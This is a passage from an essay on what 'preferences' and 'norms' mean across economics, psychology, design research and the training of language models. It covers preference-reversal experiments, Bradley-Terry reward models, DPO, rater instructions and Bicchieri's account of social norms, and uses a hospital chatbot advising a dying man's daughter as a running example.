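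In reply, Hausman agrees that nobody could carry out so much weighing. He says complete and transitive rankings are idealisations that work tolerably well when the options are few, as when someone compares three cars on a shortlist. He adds that a total ranking can be careless, ignorant or based on a whim. It is total only in the sense that all influences on choices, other than beliefs and practical constraints, act through it. He admits that some of his wording encouraged Angner's reading.

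This clarification answers the charge of bad psychology, but it also makes the word "evaluation" less informative. If a whim can be a total evaluation, calling preferences evaluations means little more than that they are rankings that influence choice. Angner could reply that economists already knew that much from the theory's axioms. Hausman's remaining reason for defining "preference" is practical. He thinks economists who understand that preferences are states of mind will ask how people form them, instead of treating them as fixed starting points.

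Guala holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that different mechanisms can produce them. He rejects both the behaviourist and the mentalist reading. He compares "preference" to "force" in physics and "fitness" in biology, which are abstract terms that cover many kinds of cause. A committee can have cyclical preferences because its members vote in pairwise contests, even if each member's own ranking is transitive. A person's cycle needs a different explanation, perhaps like the one for the shopper with her three boxes. Hausman has accepted part of this criticism and now says that his mentalist account covers only human preferences, while committees, animals and robots may have preferences of another kind. A language model could have preferences in Guala's sense without meeting any of Scheffler's conditions for valuing something.

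Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, instead defends the behavioural reading. She argues that the objection from false beliefs shows only that economists must accept a "limited mentalism" when they describe people's options. Tony, for example, was choosing among the restaurants he believed to be open. If the economist describes his options this way, his choice no longer suggests that he likes Pizza Bella Napoli better. His preference can still be a pattern in what he does or would choose.

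Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent then make different choices even though they walk through the same door, so an observer can't see what they chose. He also objects to defining a preference by what someone would choose. Predicting that a person who has never chosen between toast and bran flakes would pick toast means attributing to her a disposition that depends on what she would believe about her options. He regards such a disposition as itself a mentalist preference.

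Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, raises a difficulty for both Hausman and Thoma. Someone who prefers apples to bananas may leave an apple because she suspects it is made of wax, though she believes neither that it is wax nor that it is real. Whether she takes it depends on how confident she is that it is real and how bad a wax apple would be for her. An observer therefore needs to know her degrees of confidence as well as the options she believes she has.

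In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2020), Thoma also discusses how finely economists describe options. Her example is someone who drinks coffee one morning for its taste and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. In everyday terms, this person likes coffee better and also wants steady nerves. To fit both choices into one stable ranking, an economist must describe the options in more detail, as coffee on an ordinary day, tea before a meeting and so on. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to such detailed options. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), she recommends first describing the pattern in someone's choices and then asking which states of mind explain it, since these will often be partial evaluations.

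Thoma's method suits a supermarket that wants to forecast coffee sales, because the manager can ignore why customers buy coffee. It is less useful to a hospital whose records show that relatives open reply A more often than reply B. The relatives may think A is better, or they may expect B to contain medical instructions they won't understand. The hospital would respond differently to each explanation, so at some point it has to ask what the relatives believe, whichever definition of "preference" it adopts.

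### When the question shapes the answer

Mentalists and behaviourists can both suppose that a person has a stable ranking to discover. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence against this assumption. They offered students pairs of bets with similar average winnings, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. The students first chose between the bets in each pair, and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

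Someone with a single ranking of the bets should ask a higher price for the one she chose. But in the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, suspected that the students had answered carelessly because nothing was at stake. They repeated the experiment with real money in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). One of their pairs looked like this:

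| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safer bet** | 35 in 36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| **Long shot** | 11 in 36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Participants who played for money chose the safer bet 99 times, but put a higher price on the long shot in 69 of those cases. They chose the long shot 174 times, but put a higher price on the safer bet in only 22 of those. Random mistakes would not normally be so lopsided, and payment did not remove the effect.

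These results could mean that people's preferences are cyclical, or that choosing and pricing produce different rankings. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by also having participants choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved a cycle. In most cases participants had overpriced the long shot, setting a price higher than a sum of cash they would choose over the bet. The researchers argue that a question about dollars leads people to give more weight to the dollar prizes. A choice between two bets draws more attention to the chance of winning.

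Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found a similar effect with coffee mugs. They gave some participants a mug and asked what price they would accept for it. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Everyone would leave with either a mug or cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The researchers attributed the difference to people's dislike of losing something they have.

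The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some psychologists therefore think people construct their overall preferences when they are asked about them. These experiments support a more limited claim, because the bets had almost equal average values and few participants can have had settled views about them beforehand. Most people would choose $16 over $4 however a researcher phrased the question. Wording probably matters most when people have no firm ranking, as may well be true of a daughter who has never had to choose words for a dying parent.

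Constructing a preference isn't always a mistake either. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that reasons have no preset weights and that a person assigns the weights while deciding. If he is right, a daughter who settles on B after thinking hard about honesty and comfort can make up her mind without discovering a ranking she already had.

Some economists have responded by treating the effects as errors and trying to work out what people would have chosen without them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that these economists model each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. They argue that the economists assume the inner agent is rational without explaining how its mind works. In the mug experiment, for instance, it is unclear whether the inner agent values the mug at $7.12,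 $3.12 or some other price.

Other economists expect experience to reduce the effects. John List tested this in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). He gave each visitor at a sports-card market one of two collectable items and offered to swap it for the other. Because he assigned the items at random, about half of the visitors should have swapped. Almost half of the professional dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors did. Practice seems to help in a market where people repeatedly trade the same kinds of goods, but most families never get that much practice at telling a parent that he is dying.

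### What people say, do and make

Design researchers have their own reasons for treating stated preferences as a starting point. Elizabeth Sanders, in *From User-Centered to Participatory Design Approaches* (2002), distinguishes what people say, what they do and what they make. Interviews and surveys capture what people can put into words. Observation captures what they do, including habits they don't think to mention. When people make something, such as a collage or a rough model of a product they would like, they may express tacit knowledge, which they can't easily put into words, and latent needs, which they haven't yet recognised.

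In an interview, the daughter might say that she wants comforting words. A researcher who spends an afternoon on the ward might notice that she reads the chatbot's replies in the corridor and then hands her phone to her brother. If she were asked to mock up a helpful message, she might add a place for him to write too. She never said that she wanted to share the task, perhaps because nobody had offered her the option.

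Asking people for their reasons doesn't always uncover them. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason. Following Friedman, Kahn and Borning's advice to keep asking "Why?" can therefore produce plausible but wrong explanations, which is one reason to watch what people do as well.

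Economists have a different complaint about stated preferences, which is that people don't have to act on them. A relative who tells an interviewer that she would pay for a better chatbot doesn't have to pay. List and Craig Gallet compared 29 experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three, on average, when the payment was hypothetical. Making a collage doesn't commit anyone to anything either, and a designer has to interpret the result. One researcher could infer from a mock-up that the daughter wants her brother's help, while another could infer from the same mock-up that she wants his permission.

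Economists' remedies are real stakes, larger samples and questions that force people to give up one thing for another. Where no market exists, as with clean air, economists also use stated preferences, but they build prices and trade-offs into the survey. Real stakes are hard to reproduce on a ward, because no researcher could ethically make a family's conversation about death depend on an experimental choice. A larger survey is easier to arrange, but it could measure support only for the replies it listed, so someone would first have to learn from families that reply C was worth including.

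## Preferences in machine learning: comparisons between two outputs

In a machine-learning dataset, a preference is a row in a table. The row holds a prompt, two outputs and a label for the output that somebody chose. If a rater picks the warm reply to the daughter, the row looks like this:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| My father has asked whether he is dying. How should I answer? | Reply A, which is warm and leaves out the prognosis | Reply B, which explains how to tell him gently |

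Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, use rows of this kind from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They point out that the label is only relative. Both replies may be partly wrong, and the chosen one may be slightly better in a way that nobody recorded. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes that the row also doesn't show whether the rater was expressing a personal preference or a view of the public good. The row would be the same whether she enjoyed reading A more or judged it better overall. If she would rather have seen reply C, which suggests asking the father how much he wants to know, she can't record that.

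### Collecting the comparisons

Engineers first collect prompts and have a language model generate several outputs for each. Generation involves chance, so one model can produce both A and B. The engineers then write instructions for the raters and decide what form their answers should take. Lambert and colleagues describe projects in which raters picked the best of four outputs, chose between two, or scored and ranked a larger group.

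Engineers often convert raters' answers, whatever their format, into pairs of chosen and rejected outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The pairs keep the order but don't show whether, for example, the top two outputs were nearly tied and the third was far behind.

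### Turning choices into scores

To fit a reward model to these pairs, engineers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which links the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. The probability that A is preferred is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when A scores 2 points more. Mazeika and colleagues use a similar formula for language models' forced choices, but with a different curve and a separate variance for each option.

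In the hospital example, 70 per cent of raters chose A. Solving the equation for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

A reward model reaches such a difference by trial and adjustment. For each label, the training program calculates a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The program then changes the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. With 70 labels for A and 30 for B, three possible differences compare as follows:

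| Score difference | Predicted share choosing A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73 |

The loss is lowest when the difference is 0.85. But few real comparisons have a hundred labels. Ouyang and colleagues usually paid for only one per comparison, to save money. With a single label for A and no other data, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, so the reward model has to draw on how raters chose in other, similar conversations.

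The fitted difference of 0.85 depends only on how often raters chose A. It would be the same whether the seventy raters who chose A found it slightly more pleasant and the other thirty considered it a cruel evasion, or the seventy felt strongly and the thirty hardly cared.

### Scores without a zero

Adding the same number *c* to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, because (r(A) + *c*) − (r(B) + *c*) = r(A) − r(B). All three rows below therefore predict that 70 per cent of raters will choose A, and the labels provide no basis for favouring one row over another.

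| r(A) | r(B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 100.85 | 100 | 0.85 |
| −99.15 | −100 | 0.85 |

So the labels can't show whether either reply is good. Suppose both replies wrongly told the daughter that her father's illness was curable. Raters who didn't know the claim was false might still split 70 to 30 in favour of the warmer reply, and the reward model would learn the same difference in score.

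Comparing scores across prompts is also unsafe. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a different constant to all the scores for each prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. If a reply to the daughter scores 3 and a recipe for soup scores 1, we can't conclude from the comparisons alone that the reply is better.

Engineers set the zero point of a reward model's scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the raters averaged zero. They also had raters give each output a quality rating from 1 to 7 and mark problems such as harmful advice. These judgments bear on whether an output is acceptable, but the formula for fitting the reward model used only the comparisons.

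### Training on the scores

In the last step, engineers train the language model to earn high scores. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what raters saw, so engineers also penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. The program tries to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β). A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out here too, so the finished model is no more sensitive than the labels to whether the replies are good.

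Suppose the starting model was equally likely to generate A or B, and set aside all other replies. With a score difference of 0.85, the solution gives these results:

| β | Chance of A after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

Real training only approximates this solution, but the table shows that engineers' choice of β affects whether the chatbot reproduces the raters' split or gives the majority's reply almost every time, and no rater expressed a view on which it should do.

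Direct preference optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues' method, uses the same solution in reverse. Scores determine how likely an ideally trained model is to generate each reply, so an engineer can recover the scores from those probabilities. A reply's implied score is β × ln(*new probability* / *old probability*), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Engineers put these implied scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model directly until it fits the labels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The data are still rows of prompts, chosen outputs and rejected outputs, which don't record why a rater chose A or whether A was any good.

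### From utility theory to rater labels

Lambert and colleagues trace these methods back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to consider how probable a good or evil is as well as how great. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed. Ramsey quantified these ideas by deriving utilities from gambles, a method that von Neumann and Morgenstern refined.

Psychologists developed another way of getting numbers from comparisons. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone used judgements about pairs to build scales for things that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model in 1952. In this tradition, a judge says which of two crimes is worse without choosing anything for herself, and her answers can vary from one occasion to the next.

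The term "reward" came from research on animal learning. Researchers combined reward with human comparisons to train simulated robots and systems that played Atari games. They later applied this method to language models, first for narrow tasks such as summarising text and then for general conversation.

The word "preference" stayed the same through all these moves, but the numbers attached to it changed meaning. When the daughter is indifferent between reply B and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of reply C, the 0.8 describes her willingness to take a risk, whereas the 0.7 in the Bradley-Terry calculation describes how a group of raters divided. Both procedures produce a scale with an arbitrary zero, so they look alike, but the reward model's score need not match any single rater's utility. The arithmetic is legitimate, since economists fit similar curves to the choices of many different shoppers,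 but it would be a mistake to treat the result as the ranking of one consistent person.

Lambert and colleagues argue that engineers have inherited several assumptions in this way, including that pairwise comparisons are a suitable basis for human values. They doubt that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem justifies the practice, because people's preferences change over time and with how a screen presents the options. Labelling hundreds of examples in a row might also alter what a rater prefers. They use the term "reward model" to show that the scores are a training target rather than an accurate representation of human values.

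### Whose preference a label records

A rater can choose the reply she likes less. She may want candour but still pick A because she has been instructed to leave prognoses to doctors. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply somebody else's guideline.

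To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
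| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters in the third group disagreed with each other about as much as those in the first, and the posts they disagreed on were not systematically different. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views, even when the question refers to a standard. Such instructions produce data that are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one policy.

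The second group's high agreement shows that people could apply the guideline, but not that the guideline was right, since raters could agree just as closely when applying a bad one. So a prescriptive label is still evidence for a descriptive claim, that a post fits certain written criteria. The experiment used single posts rather than pairs of chatbot replies, so its percentages may not carry over to reward-model data, though the two ways of asking clearly apply there too.

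Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed the two approaches when they trained InstructGPT (2022). They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that checked, among other things, whether candidates agreed with the researchers about sensitive text and about which outputs were better, with a flexible cutoff of 75 per cent. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, but they also asked the contractors to infer what the user had wanted and to use their best judgement. A label could therefore combine OpenAI's policy, the contractor's own opinion and the contractor's guess about what the user wanted.

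The instructions also depended on what the ratings were for. For the training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this priority for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. If the daughter asked for a message falsely telling her father that his scan was clear, one reply might supply it, while another might decline and offer a gentle but true message. A conscientious rater could choose the first reply for the training data and the second in the final evaluations without any change in her own preferences.

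The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called these rates quite high. In an earlier project about summaries, researchers had agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Two people choosing between two outputs at random would agree half the time.

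Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their system had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". They added that the raters had been influenced by their instructions, by being paid and by who employed them. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, because their prompts determined which questions the raters saw. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

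### Extension, evidence and authority

Röttger and colleagues' distinction concerns what raters do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why developers should take account of raters' judgements, and gives three possible answers. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

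The same 70 per cent for reply A would mean something different in each case.

| Role of the raters | A question that fits the role | What 70 per cent for A means |
|---|---|---|
| **Extension** | Which reply best fits the hospital's policy? | Most raters think the policy favours A |
| **Evidence about a fact** | Given what you know, which reply is less likely to cause distress? | Most raters expect A to cause less distress |
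| **Evidence about a community** | Which reply would most families here prefer? | Most raters think families would prefer A |
| **Authority** | As a representative of patients and families, which reply should the chatbot give? | Most representatives have voted for A |

How the hospital should respond to the remaining 30 per cent also depends on what the raters are doing. If they are extending its policy, their dissent is probably error, and the hospital can overrule them. If they are reporting what families want, the disagreement may be part of the finding, and overruling them would undermine the reason for having representatives. Coyne requires such a group to be randomly chosen or representative, which rules out a team of contractors selected for agreeing with their employer. Coyne also thinks the developers probably have to consent to the group's authority.

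Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and an Anthropic project of the same year as evidence, because Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Neither project fits its class perfectly. Anthropic discussed hard cases with raters in a Slack channel, and OpenAI asked candidates during screening which cultural groups they felt able to judge for, which suggests it was interested in their own knowledge.

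He also objects that telling raters to ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves them unsure whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own opinions. This criticism is somewhat overstated, because OpenAI did define all three words in its evaluation instructions and explain how to trade them off. But it ended the instructions by telling raters to use their best judgement, so the difficulty remains in cases the definitions don't cover.

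### Labels from models, constitutions and rubrics

Many labels now come from language models instead of people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares the two outputs. Coyne reports that this is much cheaper than paying raters and that early studies found similar or better results on benchmarks. Constitutional AI, a version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, gives the model written principles to apply.

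Anthropic now uses a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. According to Anthropic, the document plays a crucial role in training, and Claude itself uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. This is close to prescriptive annotation with a model as the annotator. The resulting rows can have the same columns as before, but "chosen" then means that a model selected the output as the better fit with the constitution. If such a model chose A in 70 per cent of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry difference would again be 0.85, although no person had compared the replies.

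Coyne thinks the judgements here combine the views of the designers, who choose the principles, with the model's way of applying words such as "harmful". The model learned this from a vast amount of human writing, and it may reflect moral reasoning, common opinion or both. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, the principles are instead chosen by a group of outsiders, who may be selected to be representative, for example.

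Principles leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. The chatbot should be accurate, refer him to experts and reduce his anxiety. A rater who puts reassurance first might choose a reply telling him he is certainly healthy, while one who puts referral first would choose a reply sending him to a doctor. The label doesn't show which principle the rater put first. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) therefore treats each label, from a person or a model, as a small act of interpretation.

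Buyl and colleagues call this freedom "alignment discretion" and compare it with a judge's. Unlike a judge, a rater gives no reasons, and nobody reviews the decision before training spreads its effects across a great many conversations. They measured discretion in HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, and concluded that raters had too much of it and often used it arbitrarily. They also found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet prioritized principles quite differently from the human raters. Newer models may differ less, but replacing raters with a model can change which principle prevails even when the list of principles stays the same.

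A rubric makes some of these priorities explicit. It lists criteria for a good answer, often with points attached, and a person or a model checks them one at a time. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues were already describing models that labelled text with the help of a written rubric. A hospital's rubric might award two points for answering the daughter's question and one for suggesting that she ask her father how much he wants to know, and deduct three for a false statement about his illness. Such a rubric can score a single reply without comparing it to another, so it supplies the zero point that comparisons lack. Whoever writes the rubric decides what zero means, and could put reply A first by adding five points for warmth, without asking a family or a rater.

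## Norms as reasons, as social rules and as specifications

People use the word "norm" both for a hospital's rubric that deducts three points when a model makes a false statement and for a ward's custom that relatives leave bad news to the doctor. Both are standards for how to behave, but neither has to be a good one.

### Standards that give reasons and rules that groups have

Philosophers use "norm" in two senses. In one, a norm is a standard that gives people reasons. For example, the norm that beliefs should fit the evidence gives a juror a reason to change her mind even if every other juror ignores the evidence. In the other, a norm is a rule that a group has, such as the ward's custom.

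The word "should" doesn't show which kind of norm a speaker has in mind. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot cited the etiquette rule that an invitation in the third person should be answered in the third person. The rule applies even to guests who think it silly, but few people would say it gives those guests a reason to comply.

A social norm can still affect what someone has reason to do. If the daughter tells her father that he is dying before the doctor has spoken, her brother may feel that she went behind his back. His hurt counts against telling, even if the custom is bad, just as oncoming traffic gives a driver in Britain a reason to keep left. How much it counts is a normative question that people often skip. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) describes an ingrained tendency to conclude that whatever exists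 must be right or good. People then feel entitled to one another's conformity, although its only basis is a long habit of acting a certain way and expecting others to do the same.

### Bicchieri's conditions

Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that much of the disagreement about whether norms influence behaviour comes from confusion between different kinds of norm. She imagines a culture where bribing officials is illegal and many people personally condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. To predict whether a citizen would pay a bribe, we would need to know what she expects of other people as well as whether she condemns bribery.

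She therefore defines social norms partly through expectations. An informal rule is a social norm in a group if enough members meet the following conditions.

| Condition | On the ward |
|---|---|
| **Contingency:** she knows that the rule exists and applies to this kind of situation | The daughter knows that relatives here leave a terminal prognosis to the doctor |
| **Empirical expectation:** she believes that enough others follow it | She thinks most families wait for the doctor |
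| **Normative expectation:** she believes that enough others think she ought to follow it, and perhaps that they would penalise her if she didn't | She thinks her relatives expect her to wait, and that her aunt would stop speaking to her if she didn't |
| **Conditional preference:** she prefers to follow the rule provided that both expectations hold | She would rather wait, given what she thinks others do and expect |

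Researchers can test the fourth condition. If the daughter learned that most families on the ward tell patients themselves and that nobody minds, she should become more willing to tell her father. If she still waited, perhaps because she was afraid of getting the medical facts wrong, the social norm had not been keeping her silent.

Bicchieri also holds that a norm can exist without people following it. Her example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, repaired leaking roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would have to repay. A norm of reciprocity explains this behaviour, although an observer would have seen nobody returning a favour. Other anthropologists have disputed Turnbull's portrait of the Ik, but relatives on a ward could behave similarly, by arranging never to be alone with the father so that he has no chance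 to ask. A researcher who counted honest and dishonest answers would then have no answers to count, and would miss the norm.

Several other patterns of behaviour look like social norms from the outside. The difference appears when people come to believe that others have stopped.

| Pattern | Example | If others stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Custom** | Visitors bring fruit because patients enjoy it | Each visitor would carry on, because the fruit is still welcome |
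| **Convention** | People keep to the left in a busy corridor | Each person would switch, because the aim is to match the others |
| **Social norm** | Relatives leave the prognosis to the doctor | Many would stop waiting |
| **Moral rule** | Nurses don't torment patients | A nurse who accepts the rule would still refuse |

The boundary between customs and social norms is not always sharp. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses handwashing, which some people do for their own health and others do partly because their group expects it. The same habit can therefore be a custom for one person and a social norm for another.

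Social norms are especially useful when a rule benefits the group but burdens the person who follows it. Suppose the daughter and her brother can each either help watch over their father at night or go home to sleep. The table ranks the outcomes for the daughter, using the payoff pattern from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration of Bicchieri's account.

| | Without a norm | With a norm of sharing the nights |
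|---|---|---|
| **Both help** | Second best | Best |
| **She sleeps, he helps** | Best | Third best |
| **Both sleep** | Third best | Second best |
| **She helps, he sleeps** | Worst | Worst |

Without a norm, she does better by sleeping, whatever her brother does. If he reasons the same way, both sleep, although each would prefer that both help. With the norm, she prefers to help if he helps and to sleep if he sleeps. Both helping and both sleeping are then stable outcomes, and she chooses according to what she expects him to do. Such a norm can collapse even if no one decides that it was wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, a large group of thieves moves into an honest community, and people stop expecting honesty from one another and so lose their reason to be honest themselves.

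### Norms as clusters of attitudes

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms differently in *Explaining Norms* (2013). For them, a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of the members have attitudes that support it, such as judging that people ought to follow it, and a significant proportion know that many others have such attitudes. The definition doesn't require that members follow the principle or that their support depend on what others do. A shared moral conviction can therefore meet this definition without being a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

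The two accounts also classify some situations on the ward differently.

| What families think and do | Bicchieri | Brennan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| They think relatives should wait for the doctor, know that others agree, and wait partly for that reason | A norm that people follow | A norm |
| They privately favour telling the patient, but wait because each believes that the others would disapprove | A norm that people follow | No norm, because few people have the supporting attitude |
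| They think relatives should wait and know that others agree, but nobody waits | Perhaps a norm, but not one that people follow | A norm |

Bicchieri's account is more useful for a hospital that wants to predict what relatives will do, because it includes the mistaken beliefs in the second row. Brennan and his colleagues' account is better suited to describing the principles a community holds, including those its members fail to follow.

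Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects to theories that define norms in terms of individuals' attitudes, taking Bicchieri's as his example. These theories treat attitudes as more basic than norms, but social relationships already structure the choices people make. For instance, a daughter can't expect others to "leave it to the doctor" unless she already understands what doctors and daughters are supposed to do. This seriously challenges the claim that expectations explain what a norm is, but it is less of a problem for a researcher who asks about expectations only to predict behaviour.

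### Norms that few people want

Families who privately favour telling the patient, while each assumes that the others disapprove, are in a state of pluralistic ignorance. Each wrongly believes that its own view is unusual, and its silence helps the others to go on making the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term for landlords in a study who seemed to underestimate one another's willingness to rent to unmarried couples. However, the landlords might have exaggerated their own tolerance to the interviewer, in which case their low estimate of other landlords would have been closer to the truth.

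Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott went further in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) by correcting people's beliefs about others' views and measuring the effect on behaviour. They asked young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Privately, 87 per cent agreed, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room did. The researchers told a random selection of the men the true level of support, then offered every participant a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest.

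The men who received the information were chosen at random, so the difference is good evidence that mistaken expectations had held some of these men back. Most of the informed men still chose the gift card, so false beliefs about others were only part of the explanation. A hospital could try something similar by surveying families anonymously and publishing the result. If most of them wanted patients to hear the truth, relatives might stop expecting others to disapprove of telling them.

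Other norms persist even though people understand the harm they do. Bicchieri studied child marriage in her later work with UNICEF, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Parents may accept that their daughter would gain from staying at school, but they may also expect an older girl to have worse marriage prospects. A campaign that only explains the benefits of education does nothing about those prospects. The norm exists, and a family may have strong practical reasons to comply with it, but it still harms girls, and describing the expectations that sustain it does not justify it.

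A norm can last a long time without doing any good. Norms of racial segregation did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them against the view that norms exist because they serve society efficiently. Some norms, such as loyalty within the Mafia, also benefit one group at another's expense.

### From hen welfare to 450 square centimetres

In van de Poel's 2013 values hierarchy, norms come between general values and the requirements that a product must meet. These norms need not be rules that any group follows. One of his examples is housing for hens, which he also used in a lecture described in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018).

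| Level | Hen housing |
|---|---|
| **Value** | Animal welfare |
| **Norms** | Each hen should have enough living space; there should be laying nests |
| **Requirements for living space** | At least 450 cm² of floor per hen; a height of 40 cm over at least 65 per cent of the area |

Specification means moving down this table by translating a value into norms and requirements for a particular context. A builder can check the last row with a tape measure, which is impossible with "animal welfare". Each step adds something that the level above didn't contain. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) emphasises that the lower levels can't be deduced from the higher ones. Nobody could work out the figure of 450 cm² from the idea of welfare alone. European Union rules later required 750 cm² per hen in furnished cages, so someone could accept both the value and the norm and still reject the number.

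Moving up the table means asking what each item is for the sake of. The height of 40 cm is for the sake of enough living space, which is for the sake of welfare. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* points out that "for the sake of" covers several more specific relations. For example, floor space might be a means to healthier birds, while nesting might be part of living well as a hen. The question can also reveal that a requirement serves a purpose other than welfare. If a cage has a sloping wire floor only so that eggs roll out, the floor serves the farmer's convenience.

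One value usually needs several norms because there are several ways to fall short of it. A hen, for example, is badly off if it lacks either a nest or enough room to turn round. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* gives an example in which stakeholders regard three norms together as what privacy means in their setting, so a product that satisfied only one of them would not protect privacy as they understand it.

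The Delft Design for Values Institute's account of the lecture suggests adding a fourth level, for how the team conceives of the value. A small, clean cage might do fairly well if welfare means freedom from pain, but it fails if welfare means being able to live as hens naturally do. Someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that this question matters morally but said that his approach doesn't cover it. A team using the approach could therefore carefully justify every dimension of a cage that it should not have built.

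### A hierarchy for the hospital chatbot

Norms in a hierarchy can tell designers to do something or to refrain from it. For the value of autonomy, IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* suggests that designers should choose the option that supports users' autonomy and should not steer users' decisions. Its possible requirements include always revealing the available options and showing the pros and cons of each.

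| Value | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | Let the father decide how much he hears | Suggest asking him what he wants to know before giving a prognosis |
| **Autonomy** | Don't steer the family towards silence or disclosure | Offer at least three courses of action, with a drawback of each |
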